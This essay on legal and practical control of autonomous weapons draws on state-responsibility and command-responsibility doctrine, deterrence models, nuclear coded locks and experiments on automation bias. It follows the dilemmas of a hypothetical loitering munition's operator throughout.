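In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for violations of humanitarian law by the contras, rebels whom it financed, trained and armed. The judges held that the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place, and that even a decisive part in financing, supplying and organising the rebels was not enough. They recognised that being able to cut off military aid gave the United States potential control over the contras, but they had too little evidence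 that it had used this potential to direct them. They also noted that the contras reportedly kept fighting after the United States stopped authorising military aid in October 1984.

The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges adopted a looser test in their 1999 judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. They had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia, because this determined whether the war was international and which rules applied. They required only "overall control", which a state has over an organised armed group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity. The state doesn't have to direct each operation. The judges' evidence included the fact that Belgrade had kept paying Bosnian Serb officers' salaries. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept the stricter test for deciding whether a state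 is responsible for a group's acts.

| Test | What the state must do | Role of money and supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control (*Nicaragua*) | Direct or enforce the particular operations | Not enough, even if the group depends on them |
| Overall control (*Tadić*) | Support the group and help plan its military activity | Part of the evidence, but not enough alone |

Money and supplies resemble incentives because a state can promise more of them or threaten to withhold them. By either test, a state that pays a militia but lets it choose its own operations does not control it. Promising the munition's operator a promotion may likewise influence her strongly, but by analogy with these cases, a court would also ask whether the person promising it directed what she did. The analogy is loose because an operator, unlike most rebel groups, already belongs to a chain of command.

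The phrase "effective control" is confusing here because it has different meanings in two legal tests. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that in the law of state responsibility it means control over a wrongful act, while in command responsibility it means control over subordinates. A sleeping commander may have effective control over his operator under command responsibility while having no part in the attack she is supervising.

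### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that command responsibility can apply to the relationship between a commander and an autonomous cyber weapon, with no human subordinate in between. They say this relationship "resembles and replicates" the one between a commander and soldiers. Soldiers make their own decisions but are still subordinates because they act within a system of command. A commander can also give a weapon instructions, watch what it does, change its task and withdraw it. Whether he has effective control depends on how well he can do these things. He may lose it if the weapon acts too fast for him or enters a closed network where he cannot reach it, as Stuxnet did.

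Nobody can punish a machine, so the argument relies on the Rome Statute's word "repress", which the Bemba trial judges defined broadly enough to include restraining or holding something back. A commander could therefore repress a weapon's crimes by having engineers correct its software, or by taking it out of use. If the weapon were loose in an enemy network and he couldn't reach it, he might have to warn the enemy.

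Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison. Every weapon can be withdrawn or replaced, yet nobody calls a rifle a subordinate. She finds many of the courts' indications of effective control meaningful only for people. Applied to the invented case, some of the ten that the Bemba trial judges listed look like this:

| Evidence of effective control | Over the operator | Over the munition |
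|---|---|---|
| Giving orders | He tells her which attacks to stop | He sets the target type, area and time |
| Ensuring that they are followed | He reviews her decisions | Engineers test it, and the operator can abort |
| Promoting, removing and disciplining | He can do all three | He can only withdraw it |
| Sending forces and withdrawing them | He can reassign her | He can launch it, but recall it only if the link works |
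| Representing the group's ideology | She may share his cause | Not applicable |

Spadaro also argues that a commander who can never punish a weapon or send it to court cannot perform duties essential to being a superior, so no superior-subordinate relationship exists. That does not follow if the test is an ability to prevent *or* punish, because a commander with a working off-switch can prevent an attack. Her earlier point is stronger. The police officer in Halilović's case could both prevent and punish crimes, but he was still not a superior because there was no relationship of subordination, and an off-switch does not create one either. Correcting the software after an unlawful attack would be sensible, but as a way to prevent another attack, not as a punishment.

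The other dispute is about whether a machine can commit a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias say that the outward act, such as attacking civilians, should be enough to trigger the commander's responsibility. They compare the machine to a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. He may not be culpable, but his commander should still have stopped him. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind.

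Treating a munition as the commander's subordinate also has an odd result. A soldier who honestly mistakes a tractor for a tank has not intentionally attacked a civilian, so there is normally no such crime for his commander to answer for. But if a munition hit the tractor because of the same error, and the outward act were enough, the commander could be guilty, provided he was at fault himself, for instance because he should have known about the error. He would be answering for carelessness with a weapon under a doctrine designed for crimes by other people. If states want to punish such carelessness, creating an offence for it would be clearer than calling the munition his subordinate.

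### Controlling the operator without controlling the munition

Because the munition is not a subordinate, one person can control the operator while another controls the munition. Suppose the munition's radio link fails ten minutes after launch. The commander has effective control over the operator, because he can still dismiss her, give her orders and report her to a prosecutor, but neither of them can stop the munition. If the link works, a technician elsewhere could stop the attack by switching the munition off, even if he has no authority over the operator or anyone else.

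Under international criminal law, a commander can also be guilty of committing a crime *through* another person, for example by controlling that person's will. Buchan and Tsagourias distinguish this from effective control over subordinates. A commander who has a guard hold a gun to the operator's head might be guilty in this way, even if the operator herself has a defence. The case would be much less clear if he only threatened to remove her from her post, though he may still have effective control over her as her superior.

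Command responsibility therefore gives some support to the view that people who can impose penalties control those who face them. But courts use it to decide who should answer for a crime, and a test suited to that purpose does not necessarily identify who controls a weapon. Smith gives an example from American securities law, where the regulator defines control as having power, whether or not someone uses it. Command responsibility cases also arise after a superior's control has failed to prevent a crime, so they are poor evidence that penalties keep people obedient.

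Even so, *Command Responsibility* (Miller 2021, a different Miller from the two already mentioned) proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. The most useful parts of the model are its requirements of knowledge and prevention. Spadaro, who cites Miller, thinks commanders should understand a weapon well enough to tell whether operators are using it lawfully. They should also train operators to recognise malfunctions and deactivate the weapon, limit where and when it may operate, and obtain reports on its attacks.

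These duties become stricter after a mistake. The first time the munition hits a tractor, the operator may honestly have believed it was a tank, and perhaps neither she nor her commander has committed a crime. Afterwards, both are on notice that the munition can make this error. If the commander knows the software is likely to repeat it, he may have to take the munition out of service until engineers have fixed the software. Threatening to punish the operator would not be a substitute.

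## Do penalties and rewards control operators as reliably as locks do?

Taking a faulty munition out of service prevents its use, whatever its operators want. Threatening to punish operators works only on those who mind the punishment and think it likely. Locks seem more reliable, but they have their own faults, and they can only prevent actions, so they cannot make an operator study the vehicle on her screen.

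### When is a penalty large enough?

Economists often describe deterrence with a simple model, which Gary Becker made popular in 1968. A person breaks a rule if the gain from breaking it exceeds the chance of punishment times the penalty:

g > p × F

Suppose a force forbids the operator of the armoured-vehicle munition to leave her console during a search. She thinks that if she leaves, there is a 30% chance she will be caught and lose 10, measured in the same units as her gain from leaving. Her expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she will stay if leaving is worth 2 to her but leave if it is worth 4. Doubling either the penalty or the chance of catching her would raise the expected loss to 6, and she would stay in both cases.

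In the model, raising the penalty and raising the chance of getting caught work equally well, but perhaps not in practice. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who reviewed the evidence in 2013, concluded that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a harsher punishment does. An operator's behavior also depends on what she believes the penalty and the chance of getting caught to be. She will not respond to a doubled penalty if she has never heard of it, or if she is sure that nobody checks the console.

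A lock works regardless of what the operator believes or wants. Suppose 100 soldiers would each like to fire a weapon without permission. Firing has a value of 2 for 90 of them, 4 for eight, and 50 for the last two, who hate the enemy enough to go to prison for it. An expected loss of 3 would deter the 90, and a loss of 6 would also deter the eight, but deterring the last two would take a loss of more than 50. A lock that fails once in 100 attempts would stop about 99 of the soldiers, however much each wanted to fire.

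But if five of the 100 wanted to fire because someone was about to kill their colleagues, the lock would stop them too. Smith worries that any system that restricts soldiers' weapons could fail to recognise a threat and leave a soldier unable to defend herself. He cites a Canadian case about a law that required speed limiters in lorries. The court accepted that a limiter could put a driver in danger in some situations, but in 2015 it upheld the law as reasonable.

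With a penalty, the five soldiers could have fired and explained themselves afterwards, and their commander could have let them off. Locks are therefore best for acts that are almost never right. Penalties leave room for exceptions, which is good or bad depending on whether the person on the spot can recognise a real one.

### Locks and discipline in nuclear forces

American military doctrine distinguishes positive control (ensuring that people carry out authorised orders) from negative control (preventing unauthorised use). Heather Roff, Moyes's co-author, applies both terms to autonomous weapons in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. The two aims conflict with nuclear weapons, because whatever stops a rogue officer from launching a missile may also stop a loyal officer from obeying a genuine order.

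The political scientist Peter Feaver described two ways of dealing with this conflict in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Under assertive control, political leaders largely keep the ability to use the weapons to themselves, for instance by withholding a code, which makes unauthorised use less likely. Under delegative control, they give officers that ability and trust them to wait for orders, which makes it more likely that officers can still act if an enemy has killed the leaders or cut their communications.

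The United States moved towards assertive control in 1962, when President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks were meant to stop anyone without the code from using the weapons, including the soldiers who guarded them. Smith quotes the arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who says that Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, generally resisted technical safeguards early in the Cold War because they might make the weapons harder to use. According to one story, which the Air Force denies, the command originally set the launch code for its missiles to eight zeros. If the story is true, the people the lock was meant to restrain had made it useless. Even a lock that works whatever its user's motives are depends on the motives of the people who install and maintain it.

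Britain relied more on discipline. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Navy had opposed coded locks in the 1960s, arguing that it would be insulting to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. The navy also had a practical reason, because a missile submarine may be the only part of the government's forces to survive an attack, and a crew waiting for a code from a destroyed capital could never launch. Prime ministers write a letter for each submarine with instructions for that situation, and they depend on the officers aboard to follow it.

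Nuclear forces select their crews carefully and require several people to act together, so a launch does not depend on one person's character. In terms of the deterrence model, they try to choose people who would gain nothing from an unauthorised launch. This is sensible because no penalty would deter someone willing to start a nuclear war.

Positive control depends on discipline even in a force with coded locks. A president can prevent a launch by withholding the code, but sending the code does not make an officer turn a key. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. It wanted officers who would carry out a valid order without questioning it, and removing him showed the others what it expected. The munition's operator faces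 the same penalty for similar hesitation.

It is hard to say which method has worked better, because neither country is known to have had an unauthorised nuclear launch. Reliable officers, effective locks or luck could each explain that record.

### Locks on autonomous weapons

Geographic limits and timers give a commander negative control over a munition. They stop it from attacking outside the set area or after the set time, even if he changes his mind and wants it to continue. Smith gives the example of advanced submunitions described in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Each must be designed to attack a single target and must carry mechanisms that destroy or deactivate it. A pilot could not make them explode more indiscriminately even if he wanted to.

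Such limits can fail if an enemy jams or imitates navigation signals, which may cause a munition to mistake its position. Engineers can add a timer as a backup to the boundary. If each failed independently once in 100 flights, both would fail together once in 10,000, but a single software fault could disable both. A good lock therefore leaves the weapon harmless when the lock itself fails. A battery that the weapon needs does this when it runs flat.

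Locks may also lead people to take more risks. Smith suggests that people may be more willing to start an attack if they expect a machine to confine it to lawful targets. Suppose a better boundary halves the munition's wrongful attacks, from 0.1 per launch to 0.05. If commanders then launch it 30 times a month instead of 10, wrongful attacks rise from 1 to 1.5 a month, and more civilians die even though each launch is safer.

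He also doubts that restricting an attack is always different from choosing its targets. A commander who launches a Harpy could equally well say that he attacked every radar in an area and the Harpy merely excluded everything else, or that the Harpy chose the radars. The difference is clear for a time limit, which doesn't specify what the munition should hit. It becomes less clear as the exclusions get more detailed, because software that excludes every object except one has in effect selected the target.

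Locks are most useful for acts that a force can forbid in advance, such as attacking outside the square. Whether the operator should abort depends on what is on her screen, so the force cannot build that decision into a lock. Disabling her abort button would prevent justified aborts as well as wrongful ones, and a lock that forced her to abort every attack would make the munition pointless. The force needs her to look and judge, so it has to influence how she uses her attention.

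### Does having to answer for mistakes make people check?

Psychologists have tested whether people supervise machines better when they expect to have to explain their decisions, a condition called accountability. This is milder than a threat of removal from a post, so the results are only a rough guide to the effect of such a threat.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 2000. Students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed problems or gave wrong instructions. The aid caused many mistakes when nobody was accountable. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students dealt with 100 events each. When the aid failed to report six events, students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students working without an aid missed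 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 out of six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges contradicting the aid were accurate.

In the 2000 experiment, students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these mistakes. Having to answer for accuracy gave them a reason to check the aid against the gauges. If they had been answering only for speed, they would often have done best by following the aid without checking.

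A later experiment used a task closer to operating a weapon. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students did a simulated combat-identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but not if they were held accountable. Accountability seems to have helped more when the aid was less reliable, which is when a supervisor is most needed.

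Results from professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots used to highly automated cockpits on airline-type decisions. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable. Perhaps the experiment added little to the accountability that pilots already bring from their jobs. If so, a force that already disciplines its operators should not expect one more rule to have the effect that accountability had on students.

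A commander usually isn't standing beside the operator, as the experimenter often was in these studies. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested whether accountability works without an authority figure present. Forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared and in both players' scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify themselves. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, seems to report the same experiment. The experiment is weak evidence about accountability, because people who think nobody is recording the game may just stop trying. Nobody knows how long the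 effects last, according to Wilkins, so an operator who is attentive for eight minutes may still lose concentration by the fiftieth.

Who will judge the decision also matters. According to Wilkins, a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience. People who can guess what the audience wants may try to please it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, likewise note that anticipating someone else's preferences can make decisions worse. If everyone knows that the commander wants tanks destroyed, an operator who must answer to him has a reason to let doubtful attacks through. An independent panel that includes a lawyer would be harder to please with a bad decision.

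The operator's display may weaken the effect of penalties and rewards. M. L. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that software can create a "moral buffer", a sense of distance between a user and the harm she does. The risk is greater if she comes to see the software as an authority. She might then sincerely explain her decision to the panel by saying that the computer identified a tank.

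### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why a rational person might follow a machine that she knows to be worse than she is. Checking takes effort. If a correct decision earns a reward and an incorrect one brings a penalty, she will accept the machine's answer whenever:

chance the machine is right ≥ chance she is right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

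Suppose the operator would be right about 95% of vehicles if she studied the video, while the software is right about 90%. Studying it takes effort she values at 1, a correct decision earns her 4, and a mistake carries a penalty of 6. Being right is then worth 10 more to her than being wrong, so studying is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 1 ÷ 10, or 10 percentage points. She therefore accepts the software's answer as long as it is right at least 85% of the time, even though she would do better by looking. If the penalty rises to 46, the software has to be right at least 93% of the time for her to accept its answer, so she studies the video. A larger penalty can therefore improve her supervision, provided it applies to both kinds of mistake.

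Holstein and colleagues tested rewards in an experiment with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one they could accept the software's answer or work it out themselves. The three groups could earn the same maximum:

| Payment for a correct answer | Accepted the software's answer | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the software |
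|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it themselves | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves when the software was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The bonuses changed behaviour greatly but barely changed overall accuracy. With 60 people in each group, differences of about one percentage point deserve little confidence. The gain on photographs where people usually beat the software is more interesting, because that is where a supervisor is useful.

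Some participants chose to solve a problem themselves and then submitted the software's answer, to collect the bonus. Their answers matched the software's in 45% of cases under the flat bonus and 17% with no bonus. An armed force that rewarded its operator for opening the video would probably get her to open it more often, but she might not watch it.

The targeted bonus would be difficult to copy for the munition because it depends on the software accurately estimating when it is likely to be wrong. Software that was never trained on a certain model of combine harvester may classify it as a tank with high confidence. The operator would then get no bonus for looking, even though looking could save the driver.

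### One penalty or two?

The operator's two possible penalties, for aborting wrongly and for failing to abort, push her in opposite directions. Let q be the chance, in her judgment, that the vehicle is a tractor. If she cares only about the penalties, she aborts when:

q × chance of discovery × penalty for hitting a tractor > (1 − q) × chance of discovery × penalty for a wrongful abort

The two chances of discovery may be very different. Her console records every abort, so reviewers might find 90% of the wrongful ones. A burnt-out tractor behind enemy lines is harder to investigate, and they might find only 30% of those. With these invented figures, the rules have the following effects:

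| Penalty for a wrongful abort | Penalty for hitting a tractor | Wrongly hit tractors discovered | She aborts if she thinks the chance of a tractor is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 30% | Never high enough, unless she is certain |
| None | 10 | 30% | Above zero |
| 10 | 10 | 30% | Above 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | Above 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 90% | Above 10% |

If only one kind of mistake is penalized, one choice is always safe for the operator whatever the video shows, so she has no selfish reason to watch it. Penalizing her only for hitting a tractor at least encourages her to spare people, but it would make the munition nearly useless, and on a ship it could be fatal. The third row shows that two equal penalties can still be badly unbalanced. She lets the attack proceed even when she thinks the vehicle is more likely to be a tractor than a tank, because reviewers discover a wrongly spared tank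 three times as often as a wrongly hit tractor.

International humanitarian law protects people and objects in cases of doubt, so a threshold of 75% is far too high. The force could lower it by investigating strikes as thoroughly as it reviews aborts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations using civilian systems review the cases in which a supervisor agreed with the machine as well as those in which she disagreed. If the force cannot investigate strikes, it could reduce the penalty for a wrongful abort. With the 30% discovery rate and a penalty of 10 for hitting a tractor, the abort penalty would have to fall from 10 to about 0.37 to bring the threshold down to 10%, which in practice means not punishing honest aborts at all.

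Real operators also care about the driver, their colleagues and doing the job well, so these thresholds exaggerate the effect of penalties. But a force has designed its rules badly if it relies on its operators' consciences to counteract them.

### The moral crumple zone

Even a well-balanced penalty can punish someone who could not have prevented the failure. M. C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for a failure over which she had little control, and this protects the technological system and the people behind it.

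One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which many people blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators did make mistakes, partly because the designers had given them a panel that did not show what they most needed to know, which was whether the valve had actually closed.

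The munition's operator would be in the same position if her screen showed only a symbol marked "armoured vehicle" and her force punished her for hitting a tractor. She could avoid the penalty by aborting every attack, but she could not get better at recognising tractors. The engineers who left out the video and the official who chose 15 seconds could prevent the next mistake, but punishing her gives them no reason to.

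*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* offers a way to separate fair blame from unfair blame. It describes a weak form of the bias, in which someone follows the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, and says that this is plausibly negligence. An operator who ignores live video of a tractor fits the description, but one who has only the symbol does not, because she has nothing else to consult.

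Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone on ten flights. When the drone got into difficulty, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, software locked all but four, two or one of the actions. Participants left with one action, and so no choice between actions, chose correctly more often than everyone else. Those with two or four did no better than those with all six.

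On the last flight, every available action led to a crash. People who had been limited to one action felt less responsible than the rest, which seems reasonable. The experiment measured feelings of responsibility rather than actual responsibility, and no real drone was at risk. Still, Faas and colleagues are right to warn that a person in this position can become a scapegoat. She is officially in charge, but her only alternative to the one action is to do nothing.

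People may still blame an operator for a bad decision when a machine helped make it. In a study of advisers who worked with AI, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), clients' trust depended mainly on how the human adviser performed, even when the AI visibly found and corrected the errors. The study was about advice and trust, not weapons and punishment, so its support for this claim is indirect.

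### Can liability improve the weapon?

Defenders of liability reply that it also changes how institutions behave. A company that must pay for every tractor its software hits has a reason to improve the software, and a military that must compensate farmers has a reason to buy better displays and train its operators. Penalties on operators can have a similar effect indirectly, since operators who will be held responsible for mistakes may demand the equipment to avoid them. But that works only if they can complain or refuse a task without losing their jobs.

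The EU's AI Act divides the duties this way for civilian AI. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses it must assign competent people to do so, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. This is sensible because an overseer's tendency to trust a machine depends on her workplace and motivation as well as on the display. The Act does not cover military systems, but the same division would suit the munition, because its manufacturer chose the display and the force chose the deadline, the training and the penalties.

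Liability has to be large enough to have this effect, for the same reason that p × F has to exceed g. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models companies that claim to keep people capable of overriding their AI. A customer cannot tell from the system's output whether the claim is true. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a company can prove it by promising to pay if the system fails. If a failure would cost the customer €1 million and she has only a 50% chance of proving it, the company must promise at least €2 million to cover her expected loss. The promise would prove nothing if courts limited payment to the actual loss or if the company lacked the money to pay. Bauer's model is theoretical, and he knows of no court that has recognised this reason for enforcing a larger payment.

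For weapons, the institution may be much less likely to be held liable. The victims are often in another country, the evidence may be secret, and American law shields many military contractors who built what the government specified. The reply is therefore correct about what liability can do, but it doesn't justify a system that punishes only the operator. Where outside courts can't reach the institution, the armed force has to create the pressure itself, for example by holding the official who approved the 15-second limit responsible for the tractors that nobody could have recognised in that time.
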